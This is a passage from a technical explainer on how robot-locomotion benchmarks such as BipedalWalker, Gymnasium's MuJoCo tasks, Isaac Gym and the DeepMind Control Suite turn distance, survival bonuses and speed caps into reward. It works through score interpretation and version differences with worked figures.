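| Finishes at step 1600, quarter torque | +364 | −45 | none | 319 |
| Finishes at step 800, half torque | +364 | −45 | none | 319 |
| Finishes at step 800, quarter torque | +364 | −22 | none | 342 |

The robot may not be able to stand still for long without torque, because nothing holds its joints except the limits on how far they bend. One of gmgn's tests leaves the motors off and checks that the episode ends within 2000 steps, presumably because the robot collapses. An agent would then have to apply some torque to stand still, so its return would be slightly below zero at best.

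But standing still scores better than a short walk that ends in a fall. A robot that has learned to balance but not to walk must cover more than a quarter of the course before falling to earn a return above zero. The fast and slow finishes show that the incentive for speed is weak. Halving the time at the same torque gains 22 points, and the gain disappears if the faster walk needs twice the torque.

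The lack of a finishing bonus also makes risks less worthwhile near the end of the course. Suppose a robot can either stop safely or attempt an obstacle, and that if it tries, it will either complete the course or fall on the spot. Ignoring motor penalties, an attempt at the very start risks 100 points to gain 364, so it is worthwhile if the chance of success is above 22 per cent. With 10 units left, the robot still risks 100 points but can gain only 43, so it needs a 70 per cent chance. A robot that maximises its return may therefore stop in front of a hard obstacle near the end.

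Designers can give the agent more reason to finish by adding a bonus. *Evolution Gym* (2022), a benchmark for soft robots, does this in its ObstacleTraverser task. It rewards the robot for its displacement, adds a one-time reward of 2 for reaching the end of the terrain, and subtracts a one-time penalty of 3 for rotating more than 90 degrees. Multiwalker, like BipedalWalker, has no finishing bonus. Its episode ends "with reward 0" when the package goes off the right edge, according to PettingZoo.

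### What does a score of 300 establish?

An episode that ends in a fall can't score 300, because even a fall at the last moment, with no motor costs, leaves at most 264 points. But a robot can fall in some episodes and still solve the task, which Gym's *BipedalWalker v2*, a page on the older library's wiki, defines as averaging a reward of 300 over 100 consecutive trials. A robot that normally finishes in 800 steps at quarter torque could fall halfway in 14 of those trials and still pass. One that normally takes all 1600 steps could fall immediately in only 4.

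It is also hard to tell from a score of 300 how the robot walks. The agent observes whether each lower leg is touching the ground, but the reward does not depend on it. The robot can hop on one leg, drag the other or crawl on its knees without losing points, as long as its hull stays off the ground. Hull height and stride length do not affect the reward either. A later section describes some odd gaits that agents have found.

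The episode ends as soon as the hull passes the finish line. A robot that is toppling forward as it crosses gets the same result as one that is walking steadily, apart from the points for its lean. It only has to cross before its hull touches the ground. If both happen on the same step, the code counts a fall.

### The hardcore version

The hardcore version changes the ground and the time limit but not the reward. gmgn uses the same reward code for both versions, and its hardcore setting affects only how it builds the terrain. In the normal version, the ground is slightly uneven from start to finish. In the hardcore version, stretches of such ground alternate with obstacles that the code picks at random:

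- stumps, one or two segments wide and as tall as they are wide
- stairs, with three or four steps that lead up or down, each one segment high
- pits, two or three segments across and four segments deep.

The widest pit is 1.4 units across, narrower than the length of the hull, so the usual danger is that a leg drops in. None of the obstacles has its own reward or penalty. On a staircase, the walker earns reward only for the horizontal distance it covers. Touching a stump has no penalty unless the hull hits it, which counts as a fall.

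The hardcore version has the same start and finish, so the course is still worth 364 points and the solving score is still 300. Gymnasium allows 2000 steps instead of 1600, which lowers the average speed needed to finish from about 2.6 to 2.1 units per second. EnvPool's *Box2D*, the documentation of another implementation, lists the same limits and gives the hardcore version a separate name, BipedalWalkerHardcore-v3.

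The extra time does not increase the number of points a robot can lose to motor torque and still reach 300. Full torque for 2000 steps would subtract 224 points, and a robot that takes the whole time can average only about 29 per cent of full torque if it is to reach that score. It must therefore either finish sooner or cross the harder ground with less torque per step than a robot that uses the full time in the normal version.

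## How do the MuJoCo locomotion tasks turn displacement into reward?

The MuJoCo locomotion tasks reward a robot on each step for how far it has just moved forward. Over an undiscounted episode, these rewards add up to the distance between the robot's starting and finishing points, multiplied by a constant. All the tasks subtract a penalty for motor use. Four of the six also add a fixed survival bonus for every step in which the robot stays within certain limits of height and posture. The bonus for standing still for a whole episode equals the reward for travelling 8 metres in Walker2d and 60 metres in Humanoid.

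The six tasks are part of Gymnasium, which the Farama Foundation maintains. The two-legged runner HalfCheetah, the one-legged Hopper and the two-legged Walker2d all move in a vertical plane. Swimmer is a chain of three links in a viscous fluid. Ant has four legs and Humanoid has arms and legs, and both can move in any direction. The figures below are for version 5 of these tasks, which came out with Gymnasium 1.0.0 on 8 October 2024, according to the Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Release Notes*.

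### From position to reward

On each step, the forward reward is

w × (x after the step − x before it) / dt,

where x is the forward position in metres of a chosen point on the robot, w is a weight and dt is the length of the step in seconds. MuJoCo advances the simulation in small increments of fixed length, called timesteps. The environment applies each of the agent's actions for several timesteps in a row, and the number of them is the frame skip. So dt is the frame skip times the timestep. For HalfCheetah, the Farama Foundation's *Half Cheetah* gives a frame skip of 5 and a timestep of 0.01 seconds, which makes dt 0.05 seconds.

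With a weight of 1, the forward reward is displacement divided by time, which is the robot's average speed during the step in metres per second. A cheetah that moves 0.3 metres in one step averages 6 metres per second and earns 6 points. If it runs all six motors at half torque, it loses 0.15 points for motor use, leaving a reward of 5.85 for the step.

The Farama Foundation's *Release Notes* for MO-Gymnasium reproduce HalfCheetah code in which the reward has the same form, a weight times the forward velocity minus the control cost. These tasks calculate velocity from two positions. In Gym's older Hopper code, copied on the personal web page *2020 01 12 Mujoco* (2020), the step function stores the x position, runs the simulation, reads the x position again and divides the difference by the elapsed time, dt.

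An older Farama Foundation documentation page reverses the subtraction in Hopper's reward formula, printing it as the position before the action minus the position after it. That formula would reward hopping backwards. The same paragraph describes the reward as positive for forward hops, so the error is in the printed formula, not the task.

Because w and dt are the same on every step, the sum over an episode telescopes:

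w × (x_T − x₀) / dt.

HalfCheetah's time step is 0.05 seconds, so each metre of net displacement is worth 1 / 0.05 = 20 points. A forward return of 10,000 means the robot finished 500 metres ahead of where it started. An episode lasts 1000 steps, or 50 seconds, so the cheetah averaged 10 metres per second. Distance can also be estimated closely from the total score, because the control cost cannot exceed 600 points per episode. A cheetah that scores 10,000 in total has covered between 500 and 530 metres.

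### Distance as the objective

As the first section explained, the distance covered in a running task is the objective itself and not a hint, so the end value x_T belongs in the return. Rocking back and forth adds nothing to the return, because a cheetah that moves forward by 0.1 metres earns 2 points and loses them when it moves back. If the code ignored backward movement, as the bicycle reward did, a cheetah that rocked like this for a whole episode would collect 1000 points without making any progress.

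But the forward term rewards distance regardless of how the robot covers it. A cheetah gets the same forward reward per metre whether it runs, slides on its head or somersaults. HalfCheetah and Swimmer also have no limits on posture, and their episodes never end early, so a cheetah that has turned over can keep moving along the ground for the rest of its 50-second episode. Some trained agents do run on their backs, as the section on observed exploits describes.

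Only displacement along the x-axis counts. Ant and Humanoid can also drift sideways, but this does not in itself change the reward. An Ant that runs at 45 degrees to the x-axis has to cover 1.41 metres for every metre that counts. The agent observes its forward velocity, as in BipedalWalker, but by default it does not observe its x-coordinate. The documentation describes this omission as a way to encourage behaviour that does not depend on position.

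These MuJoCo tasks reward an average speed computed from two positions, so the sum is exactly the net displacement. Some other suites, described in the next section, reward speed directly. A reward based on the velocity at the end of each step would only approximate the displacement, so a robot that lurched forward at the end of each step and slipped back in between could earn reward without making net progress.

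### The six tasks side by side

The figures in the table are the version 5 defaults from the Farama Foundation's documentation for *Half Cheetah*, *Swimmer*, *Hopper*, *Walker2D*, *Ant* and *Humanoid*. The last column shows whether the term telescopes over an episode.

| | HalfCheetah | Swimmer | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant | Humanoid | Telescopes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point whose x counts | front tip | front tip | torso | torso | torso | centre of mass | |
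| dt, in seconds | 5 × 0.01 = 0.05 | 4 × 0.01 = 0.04 | 4 × 0.002 = 0.008 | 4 × 0.002 = 0.008 | 5 × 0.01 = 0.05 | 5 × 0.003 = 0.015 | |
| Forward weight | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.25 | yes |
| Control cost weight | 0.1 | 0.0001 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.5 | 0.1 | no |
| Contact cost weight | none | none | none | none | 0.0005 | 0.0000005 | no |
| Survival bonus per step | none | none | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 | no |
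| Episode ends early if | never | never | height is 0.7 m or less, tilt reaches 0.2 rad, or another state value reaches ±100 | height leaves 0.8–2.0 m or tilt exceeds 1 rad | height leaves 0.2–1.0 m | height leaves 1.0–2.0 m | |

Walker2d and Ant episodes also end if a state value stops being finite, which happens when the simulation breaks down. All six tasks cut an episode off after 1000 steps.

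The documentation is inconsistent on two points that the table resolves. The description of Walker2d's reward refers to the displacement of a front "tip", but the list of observations gives the same coordinate as the torso's. For Humanoid, the text gives a timestep of 0.001 seconds but then multiplies 5 by 0.003 to get 0.015, which is correct only if the timestep is 0.003 seconds.

The choice of tracked point has little effect on the score, because only the point's first and last positions count. A humanoid can shift its centre of mass forward by swinging its arms, but it loses the gain when the arms swing back. If it ends the episode with its arms stretched out and its centre of mass 10 centimetres further forward, it keeps about 8 points.

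### Motors and contact

The control cost is the weight times the sum of the squared motor settings. Because of the square, full torque for one step incurs twice the penalty of half torque for two steps, whereas BipedalWalker's linear penalty is the same for both. The MuJoCo tasks therefore favour spreading effort evenly over time and across the motors.

The control penalty matters much more in some tasks than in others. A Swimmer that runs both motors at full torque for an entire episode loses 0.2 points, which it can recover by moving 8 millimetres. For practical purposes, Swimmer rewards distance alone (though its results depend heavily on the discount factor, as a later section discusses). An Ant that runs its eight motors at full torque loses 4 points per step, or 4000 per episode, which equals the reward for travelling 200 metres.

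In Ant, running every motor at half torque incurs a control cost equal to the survival bonus of 1 point per step. An untrained agent that picks each motor setting uniformly at random between −1 and 1 loses about 1.33 points per step to this cost. Unless it moves forward, it scores higher the sooner its episode ends, until it learns to use its motors less.

The contact cost penalises the forces between the robot and its surroundings. For Ant, the code clips each of the 78 force readings to between −1 and 1 before squaring it, so the cost can't exceed 0.039 points per step, or 39 points per episode, which is about the reward for moving forward 2 metres.

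The Humanoid documentation is less clear about how large the contact cost can get. In the formula, the squared forces are capped at 10 before being multiplied by the weight, so the cost could never exceed 0.000005 points per step. In the parameter list, the cap applies to the cost itself, which could then reach 10 points per step, twice the survival bonus. The second reading is more plausible, since a penalty as small as the first allows would serve no purpose.

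### What standing still is worth

The survival bonus rewards the robot for being in an acceptable state, whatever it does there, so it does not cancel when the robot returns to where it started. A Walker2d robot that moves forward and back ten times earns no net reward for the movement but still collects 1 point per timestep.

The next table converts the full-episode bonus into distance by dividing it by the reward for one metre, w / dt. The fourth column gives the control cost of running every motor at full torque for the whole episode.

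| Task | Length of a full episode | Points per metre | Control cost at full torque | Bonus for a full episode | Distance worth the same |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 50 s | 20 | 600 | 0 | 0 m |
| Swimmer | 40 s | 25 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 m |
| Hopper | 8 s | 125 | 3 | 1000 | 8 m |
| Walker2d | 8 s | 125 | 6 | 1000 | 8 m |
| Ant | 50 s | 20 | 4000 | 1000 | 50 m |
| Humanoid | 15 s | 83.3 | 272 | 5000 | 60 m |

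In both Ant and Walker2d, the bonus for one step of standing equals the forward reward for one step at 1 metre per second. Standing looks much more valuable in Ant only because an Ant episode lasts about six times as long. In Humanoid, the bonus is 5 and the forward weight is 1.25, so one step of standing earns as much as the forward reward for one step at 4 metres per second, which is a running speed for a person.

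A robot that walks without falling also collects the bonus. The bonus affects which behaviour is best only because falling ends the episode, and the robot loses the bonuses for the remaining steps. The bonus therefore acts as a penalty for falling that shrinks as the episode goes on. If every episode lasted 1000 steps, it would add the same amount to each.

Ignoring the control cost, a Walker2d robot earns 1000 points by standing for a whole episode, or 3 points per step by running at 2 metres per second. Running therefore earns more only if the robot stays up for more than 333 steps, which takes it about 5.3 metres. A Humanoid earns 5000 points by standing and 7.5 points per step by running at the same speed, so it has to stay up for 667 steps and cover 20 metres before running earns more. An agent that has learned to balance but runs badly can therefore earn more by standing still, and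 a later section describes some agents that do this.

Without a bonus, any forward movement, even a dive, would earn more reward than standing still. None of these tasks has a terminal reward, so falling incurs no fixed penalty like the −100 in BipedalWalker. The last step also earns its ordinary forward reward. In the older Hopper code that *2020 01 12 Mujoco* reproduces, the step function computes the forward reward without checking whether the robot is upright, so the robot is rewarded for the distance it covers while falling.

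A rough model of the Walker2d robot is a rigid stick that pivots at its foot, with its torso 1.25 metres up. If it topples forwards, its torso moves 0.96 metres before it drops below the height limit of 0.8 metres. This earns 120 points, plus the bonus for each step of the fall. An agent that can balance does better by standing, which earns 1000 points, but falling forwards is still the best option for an agent that will fall within a second whatever it does.

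Posture enters the reward only through the limits that end an episode. Hopper's torso may tilt by no more than about 11 degrees, while Walker2d's may tilt by up to 57. Ant and Humanoid have limits on the torso's height but not its orientation, so an Ant on its back counts as healthy as long as its torso stays more than 0.2 metres above the ground.

### Reading a score

The same return can represent different distances in different tasks. Gymnasium lists a reward threshold of 3800 for Hopper. A hopper that stays up for the whole episode gets 1000 of those points from the bonus, so it needs to cover 22.4 metres, at 2.8 metres per second. A cheetah would have to cover 190 metres to earn a forward return of 3800. Ant has a threshold of 6000, which takes at least 250 metres over a full episode, or 300 if the torque penalty cancels the bonus.

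In tasks with a survival bonus, very different behaviours can also earn the same score. If costs are ignored, a Humanoid that walks at 0.8 metres per second for the full 15 seconds covers 12 metres and scores 6000. One that runs at 4 metres per second and falls after 600 steps covers 36 metres and also scores 6000. A reader needs the episode length or the separate reward terms, which version 5 supplies after every step, to tell them apart.

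Users can alter these conversions by changing the weights or the frame skip. Doubling the frame skip doubles dt, so a metre earns half as many points. A robot moving at a constant speed still earns the same reward per step, but its 1000 steps last twice as long, and standing through them earns as much as moving twice as many metres as before. In its announcement of version 5, the Farama Foundation recommends a dt between 0.01 and 0.1 seconds for people who load their own robot models. Hopper and Walker2d, at 0.008, fall just below that range. The foundation also advises people using their own models to set the control cost to zero at first and raise it as needed, so a score from "Ant-v5" with a different robot may have been calculated with a different reward function.

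### The reward fixes in version 5

In the four tasks with a survival bonus (Hopper, Walker2d, Ant and Humanoid), version 5 gives the bonus only when the robot is healthy, meaning within its limits. Earlier versions gave it on every step.

Under the default settings, the fix removes only one bonus from each episode that ends in a fall, because the episode stops as soon as the robot becomes unhealthy. That bonus is 5 points in Humanoid and 1 in the other tasks. A robot that stays up for all 1000 steps scores the same as before.

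According to the Farama Foundation, the fix speeds up learning. The announcement gives no figure for the gain and refers readers to a GitHub issue for details. Any gain probably comes early in training, when most episodes are short, because the missing point is a twentieth of the survival reward for a hopper that falls after 20 steps but a negligible share for one that falls after 900.

Comparing Walker2d-v4 and Walker2d-v5 scores can't isolate the effect, because version 5 also changed the robot. In earlier versions the left foot had a friction value of 1.9 and the right foot 0.9, and now both have 1.9. The Farama Foundation notes that the right foot slides less as a result and needs more force to move.

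The second fix concerns the contact cost. A bug kept this cost at zero in Humanoid-v4, and version 5 restores it with the same defaults as version 3. Ant-v4 did not have the bug, but it included the contact cost only if the user switched contact forces on. Version 5 always includes it. The fix did not affect HalfCheetah, Swimmer, Hopper or Walker2d, which have no contact cost.

The fault predates version 4. In the GitHub issue *Contact forces are zero in Ant-v2/v3*, users reported that the forces were zero under MuJoCo 2.0 in both Ant and Humanoid, and that rewards therefore differed from those under earlier releases of the simulator. JamesKCS (2022), in *Contact forces are still zero in Ant-v2*, ran 10 million steps with random actions and found that all 84 contact-force observations were zero throughout. Two papers could therefore both report results on Humanoid-v3 while only one had a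 working contact cost, if they used different MuJoCo releases.

The decision to leave contact forces out of Ant-v4 by default also had a weak basis. A GitHub bug report, reposted in Lightrun's *MuJoCo.Ant contact forces being off by default*, traces the decision to an experiment that compared Ant with and without contact forces. The two versions used different reward functions, so their scores were not comparable. The version without contact forces could have scored higher just because it had no contact penalty.

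The announcement also gives no figure for the contact cost's effect on performance, and refers to the linked issues instead. In Ant, the cost can lower the score by at most 39 points per episode, less than 1 per cent of the 6000-point threshold. The direct effect could be larger in Humanoid, if the limit of 10 points per step applies to the cost itself. Ant-v5 also includes the 78 force readings in the agent's observations by default, which raises the number of observed values from 27 to 105 and could alter learning even if the penalty has little effect.

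Some corrections affect only the diagnostic values that the environment reports alongside the reward. In earlier versions of Ant, the control cost entry sometimes contained the contact cost instead. The reported positions of Ant and Humanoid lagged by one simulator timestep, which is 5 centimetres for an Ant running at 5 metres per second. Anyone using saved logs to split old scores into their components has to allow for the incorrect cost entry but can ignore the position lag.

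### HumanoidStandup

HumanoidStandup, a MuJoCo task with the same humanoid body, does not use a difference. The robot starts on the ground and has to get up and remain standing. According to the Farama Foundation's *Humanoid Standup*, the reward for height is "not a relative reward". On each step it is the torso's height, rather than its change in height, divided by dt. The task also adds 1 point per step and subtracts control and contact costs. Every episode lasts 1000 steps.

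The table compares this reward with a difference form of the same potential. It assumes a torso height of 0.1 metres when the robot is lying down and 1.4 metres when it is standing, and uses the documented dt of 0.05 seconds. It treats getting up as instantaneous and leaves out the costs and the constant 1 point per step.

| Behaviour | Height on every step | Change in height |
|---|---|---|
| Stands up after 100 steps and stays up | 25,400 | 26 |
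| Stands up after 900 steps and stays up | 4,600 | 26 |
| Stands up after 100 steps, falls back after 500 | 12,400 | 0 |
| Sits at 0.7 m throughout | 14,000 | 12 |

Under the difference form, getting up early would earn no more than getting up late, since only the final height counts. The control cost would make waiting better, because it subtracts up to 0.27 points per step at full torque, and holding a standing posture for hundreds of steps could use up the 26 points. The best plan would be to lie still for most of the episode and get up just before the end. Rewarding the height itself means the robot earns more for each step it spends upright than for each step on the ground, which suits a task whose aim is to stay upright.

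In HumanoidStandup, the episode continues after the robot stands up, so rewarding its state does not encourage it to delay standing. However, the reward depends only on the height of the torso, so a robot propped up on its arms gets the same reward as one on its feet if their torsos are equally high.

The documented dt may be an error. Humanoid has the same body and frame skip, and its documentation gives a dt of 0.015 seconds. With that value, every figure in the table would be 3.3 times as large, but the order of the four behaviours would stay the same under both forms.

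## Which other simulators pay for differences, and which for speed?

Roboschool, PyBullet and Isaac Gym reward their running robots for getting closer to a distant target, so the progress term telescopes as it does in Gymnasium's MuJoCo tasks. OmniGibson applies the same rule to any potential the task designer supplies. Other suites, including the DeepMind Control Suite, reward the robot's current speed and often cap the reward at a target speed. Those rewards do not add up to distance covered, and some are as high for running in circles as for running straight.

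### A target one kilometre away

OpenAI released Roboschool when Gym's MuJoCo tasks still required a paid licence. According to OpenAI's announcement, eight of Roboschool's twelve environments were free alternatives to the MuJoCo tasks, rebuilt on the open-source Bullet physics engine. In September 2019 OpenAI retired Roboschool and recommended PyBullet, the Python interface to Bullet, which has its own versions of the locomotion tasks.

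*PyBullet Ant Environment*, a page of notes on the four-legged task, places a target 1 kilometre from the start and lists these reward terms:

- staying up: +1 on each step, or −1 if the centre of the torso drops to a height of 0.25 or less, which also ends the episode
- progress: the change in the distance to the target since the previous step
- electricity: a cost for turning the joints, plus a smaller-scale cost for holding torque in a motor that isn't turning
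- joint limits: a cost for each joint at the end of its range
- foot collisions: currently 0.

The notes calculate progress as the new distance minus the old one, which would reward the ant for walking away from the target. The potential has to be the negative of the distance to reward the ant for approaching the target.

According to the notes' list of terms, a fall changes only the survival term, which is 2 points lower than on a healthy step. The reward still includes the last change in distance.

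Unlike the motor penalties in the previous sections, which depend only on the agent's motor settings, the electricity cost also depends on how fast each joint turns. OpenAI describes Roboschool's humanoid as having a more realistic energy cost, torque multiplied by angular velocity. A motor that turns a joint quickly is therefore penalized more than one that applies the same torque to a joint that barely moves.

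*GPU-Accelerated Robotic Simulation for Distributed Reinforcement Learning* (2018) compares the reward weights in several humanoid tasks. For Roboschool, it lists 2 points per step for staying up and a weight of 1 on running speed, so staying up adds as much reward per step as moving at 2 metres per second. In Gymnasium's Humanoid, the equivalent speed is 4 metres per second.

*Learning to Locomote* (2020) trained agents in PyBullet's Walker2D with this bonus set to 0, 1 or 5. The default of 1 gave clearly higher test rewards than either alternative. Without the bonus, agents had trouble learning even a basic walk, and with a bonus of 5 they neglected the other reward terms.

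A difference reward can also do without a survival bonus. *Sim-to-Real* (2018) trained the Minitaur, a small four-legged robot, with the reward

(p_n − p_{n−1}) · d − 0.008 × Δt × |τ · q̇|.

p_n is the position of the robot's base after step n, d is the desired running direction, Δt is the length of a step, τ holds the motor torques and q̇ the motor velocities. Summed over steps, the first term equals the net distance covered in direction d. The second approximates the mechanical energy used, and in standard units the penalty for 125 joules cancels the reward for one metre of progress. Both terms are zero when the robot stands still on locked joints.

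Unlike the MuJoCo tasks, the Minitaur reward does not divide displacement by time, so a metre is worth 1 point whatever the step length.

### The stored potentials in Isaac Gym

Isaac Gym is NVIDIA's simulator for training many robots at once on a graphics processor. Rofunc, a robot-learning library, includes the code for its Ant task under NVIDIA's copyright notice. The code places the target at x = 1000 metres and defines

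Φ = −(horizontal distance to the target) / dt.

On each step it copies the old value of Φ into a variable named prev_potentials, computes the new value and stores it in potentials. The reward for a step without a fall is

Φ(s') − Φ(s) + 0.5 + upright bonus + heading bonus − action cost − energy cost − joint-limit cost.

Suppose dt is 1/60 of a second and, in that time, the ant's distance to the target falls from 990.00 to 989.95 metres. Its potential rises from −59,400 to −59,397, so the ant receives 3 points for an average speed of 3 metres per second. The survival bonus of 0.5 brings the total to 3.5 before the other terms.

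The distance is measured to a single point, so an ant that drifts sideways loses a little reward, but the target is so far away that the effect is small. An ant that ends up 10 metres to one side of its starting point is 5 centimetres further from the target and has lost 3 points.

At the start of each episode, the code sets both stored values to the potential of the starting position. Without this, an ant that had run 50 metres before falling would lose 3000 points on the first step of its next episode, because the simulator had moved it back to the start. If the ant falls, the code replaces the entire reward for that step with a fixed value, death_cost, so the sum leaves out the last difference, as it does in BipedalWalker.

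The other bonuses reward the ant's state and do not telescope. The ant gets the upright bonus while its torso leans less than about 22 degrees from vertical, and the full heading bonus while it faces within about 37 degrees of the target. Beyond that, the heading bonus is smaller. *GPU-Accelerated Robotic Simulation* uses bonuses with the same thresholds, worth 0.05 and 0.5 points. With those values and a survival bonus of 2, a humanoid that stands upright and faces the target earns 2.55 points per step without moving, before penalties.

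Rofunc's copy of the Humanoid task has the same potential and a survival bonus of 2. Its joint-limit penalty grows gradually once a joint passes 98 per cent of the way to either limit. The Ant penalty counts only joints close to their upper limit, so an ant can hold a joint against its lower limit without being penalised. *Going Beyond Heuristics by Imposing Policy Improvement as a Constraint* (2025) also prints the Humanoid reward function, whose inputs include the same two potentials.

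*Isaac Gym* (2021) describes a different kind of reward for Trifinger, a three-fingered robot hand. This reward includes the change in each fingertip's distance from the object, but only for the first 50 million timesteps of training. After that, the reward depends on the object's position and orientation and on how fast the fingertips move.

The four-legged ANYmal gets a reward for matching a commanded velocity. The main term is

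exp(−|v* − v|² / 0.25) × dt,

where v* is the commanded horizontal velocity and v is the actual one. If the command is 1 metre per second, a robot at exactly that speed earns 1 × dt per step. It earns 0.37 × dt at 0.5 metres per second and the same at 1.5, so extra distance can lower its reward. A robot that walks at 1 metre per second half the time and stands still otherwise earns an average of 0.51 × dt. One that walks steadily at half speed covers the same distance but earns only 0.37 × dt.

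Isaac Lab, which *Booster Gym* (2025) describes as NVIDIA's extension of Isaac Gym into a more general platform, includes tasks of this kind. Its *Source code for isaaclab.envs.mdp.rewards* defines shared reward functions that a designer combines in a configuration file. The configuration for the H1 humanoid, reproduced in Modulabs' *H1 RewardsCfg 설정*, gives velocity tracking a weight of 1 and termination a weight of −200. The fact that a task runs in Isaac Lab therefore doesn't show whether its progress term telescopes.

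### When the goal moves

OmniGibson, a simulator from Stanford's BEHAVIOR project, has a built-in difference reward called *potential_reward*. The designer supplies a function that computes the potential, such as the distance to a goal. Lower potentials are better, so the reward is the old potential minus the new one, multiplied by a weight that is 1 by default. A robot that goes from 5.0 to 4.8 metres from its goal earns 0.2 points.

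The component stores the new potential after every step and computes the starting value when an episode resets. It calculates the difference the same way on every step, including the last, so the sum telescopes exactly unless other code changes the result.

A moving goal complicates this. Suppose the robot starts 5 metres from the goal and reaches it, earning 5 points, and the task then moves the goal 4 metres away in the same episode. The stored potential is still 0, so the next step gives a reward of 0 − 4 = −4. The robot loses 4 points because it reached the goal, and regains them only by walking to the new one. After it reaches ten more goals at the same spacing, its total is still 5.

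If the designer recomputes the stored potential whenever the goal moves, the jump in potential does not count. The robot then earns 5 points for the first goal and 40 for the next ten, or 45 in total. The sum telescopes separately for each goal, so the robot still cannot gain by circling on the way, but it does gain by reaching more goals. The reset function accepts a list of environments, so a task could call it when the goal moves, but the component does not do so automatically.

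This matters in Roboschool's HumanoidFlagrun, for example, where a humanoid runs towards a flag whose position changes at random. The distance to the flag can therefore jump without the humanoid moving.

### Speed at one moment

A physics engine can provide a robot's speed at any instant, so a designer can use it as the reward without storing a previous position. But the sum of these speeds, multiplied by the duration of a time step, only approximates the distance covered.

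Suppose a step lasts 0.05 seconds and contains five simulator timesteps. A robot moves forward at 1 metre per second for the first four and at 2 metres per second for the last, so it covers 0.06 metres at an average of 1.2 metres per second. Over 1000 such steps it covers 60 metres, but a reward based on its speed at the end of each step would credit it with 100 metres.

The error can also reward a robot that goes nowhere. If the robot slides back at 0.25 metres per second for the first four timesteps of each step and forward at 1 metre per second for the fifth, its net displacement is zero. A reward based on its speed at the end of each step would still credit it with 50 metres after 1000 steps.

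In ordinary running, most of these errors cancel. If a robot's speed follows a sine wave between 1 and 3 metres per second over a stride of eight steps, the eight sampled speeds average exactly 2, which is the true average. Large errors build up only when the speed changes in the same way within every step. An agent would find it harder to produce this pattern on purpose because it holds each action fixed for the whole step, although an impact with the ground can change the speed abruptly. Steady acceleration from rest to 10 metres per second produces a total error of only 0.25 metres.

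PyTorchRL, a library of learning algorithms, contains a substitute reward of this kind for PyBullet's HalfCheetah. It takes the forward velocity from the state before the action and subtracts 0.1 times the sum of the squared motor settings. An action therefore affects the speed reward one step late, and any speed gained on the final step earns nothing. This makes little difference over a long run, but scores from the two reward functions are not exactly interchangeable.

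### What a cap on speed changes

The DeepMind Control Suite, a set of practice tasks built on MuJoCo, makes a larger change. *GPU-Accelerated Robotic Simulation* describes the suite's humanoid reward as running speed multiplied by one factor for how upright the robot is and another for how strongly it uses its motors. Poor posture therefore reduces the reward for speed, unlike in Gymnasium, where the reward terms are added.

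ManiSkill's *Source code for mani_skill.envs.tasks.control.humanoid* calculates the speed factor for a humanoid task in this style from the horizontal speed of the centre of mass, in any direction. The factor rises linearly from 0 at rest to 1 at the target speed, 10 metres per second by default, and stays at 1 above that. MotrixLab's *3D Humanoid Robot* instead uses velocity along a target direction for its walking task, with a default target of 1 metre per second.

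The table shows the average reward per step from three speed terms, with a target of 10 metres per second in the capped versions. In the last column, moving backwards is assumed to earn 0. The figures exclude posture, motor use and the time needed to turn.

| Behaviour | Net displacement divided by time | Speed in any direction, capped | Forward speed, capped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs straight at 5 m/s | 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
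| Runs straight at 10 m/s | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Runs straight at 20 m/s | 20 | 1 | 1 |
| Runs straight, half the time at 5 m/s and half at 15 m/s | 10 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Runs back and forth at 10 m/s | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Runs in a circle at 10 m/s | 0 | 1 | 0.32 |

With a cap, a robot earns no extra reward by giving up posture to go faster than the target. The cap also favors a steady pace over an uneven one that covers the same distance, because going faster than the target can't make up for the reward lost in slow periods.

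But if the reward counts speed in any direction, the circling robot gets the same reward as one that runs straight. That is acceptable if the designer only wants the robot to run, but not if it has to get somewhere. Rewarding only forward speed reduces the reward for circling but doesn't remove it, because the reward never falls below 0, with or without the upper cap. The bicycle reward has the same flaw.

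The main advantage of bounded rewards is that scores are easier to interpret. If the reward for each step is at most 1, the return for a 1000-step episode is at most 1000 for any robot. *dm_control* (2020) presents the Control Suite's common reward structure as a way to make learning curves interpretable and combine results across tasks. Returns in Gymnasium's MuJoCo tasks have no such fixed maximum.

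The Control Suite's tasks also run on newer simulators. *MuJoCo Playground* (Zakka, Tabanpour and colleagues, 2025) introduced a framework that trains robot controllers on a single graphics processor and includes a reimplementation of the suite's tasks. *Scalable Maximum Entropy Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Policies via Adjoint Matching* (2026) tests its method on 20 of those tasks.

### One hopper, two tasks

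Gym and the Control Suite both include a one-legged hopper that has to move forward without falling. Voelcker, Hussing and Eaton (2024) used the two versions in *Can we hop in general?* to test whether an algorithm that does well on one also does well on the other.

The tasks differ in more than the progress term. The Control Suite's hopper has an extra torso link and an extra joint to control. Its reward stays between 0 and 1 on every step, and a fall does not end the episode. If the hopper falls after 50 steps and cannot get up, it gets no reward for the remaining 950. In Gym, a fall ends the episode, so the same 1000 steps would allow 20 attempts of that length.

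Voelcker and colleagues compared three reward-driven algorithms on the Gym and Control Suite versions of the hopper, with 30 runs for each result. SAC learns directly from experience, while MBPO and ALM also learn a model of how the environment behaves. On Gym's hopper, MBPO and ALM matched or beat SAC. On the Control Suite's, SAC did poorly and the other two earned no reward. A researcher who used only one version would therefore conclude that learning a model helps or hurts, depending on the version.

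To test whether early termination explained the gap, they also ran Gym's hopper without it. SAC and ALM scored about as well as before, but MBPO did worse. Early termination therefore cannot fully explain the gap, at least for SAC and ALM. The experiment did not separate the effect of the reward from that of the extra joint, so it does not show that a displacement reward is easier to learn from than a bounded one.

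The choice of algorithms may also have favoured Gym. The papers that introduced them all reported results on Gym's hopper, and the experiment kept their usual settings for both versions. Moderate tuning did not make MBPO or ALM succeed on the Control Suite's hopper. But Voelcker and colleagues note that TD-MPC2, which also learns a model, performs strongly there.

They found a similar contrast with DIAYN, an algorithm designed to learn behaviours that are easy to tell apart, without using the task's reward. In the original experiments, on a hopper whose episodes ended when it fell, DIAYN learned a variety of moving skills. On the Control Suite's hopper, almost all the skills they displayed settled into a fixed pose within 50 to 100 steps. A pose on the ground is easy to distinguish from other poses, and without early termination the hopper can hold it for the rest of the episode. Since DIAYN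 does not use the reward, this difference cannot come from how either suite rewards progress.

### The suites side by side

The last column shows whether the progress term alone telescopes over an undiscounted episode. Survival bonuses, energy penalties and joint-limit penalties do not telescope in any of these tasks.

| Suite or task | What the progress term rewards | Telescopes? |
|---|---|---|
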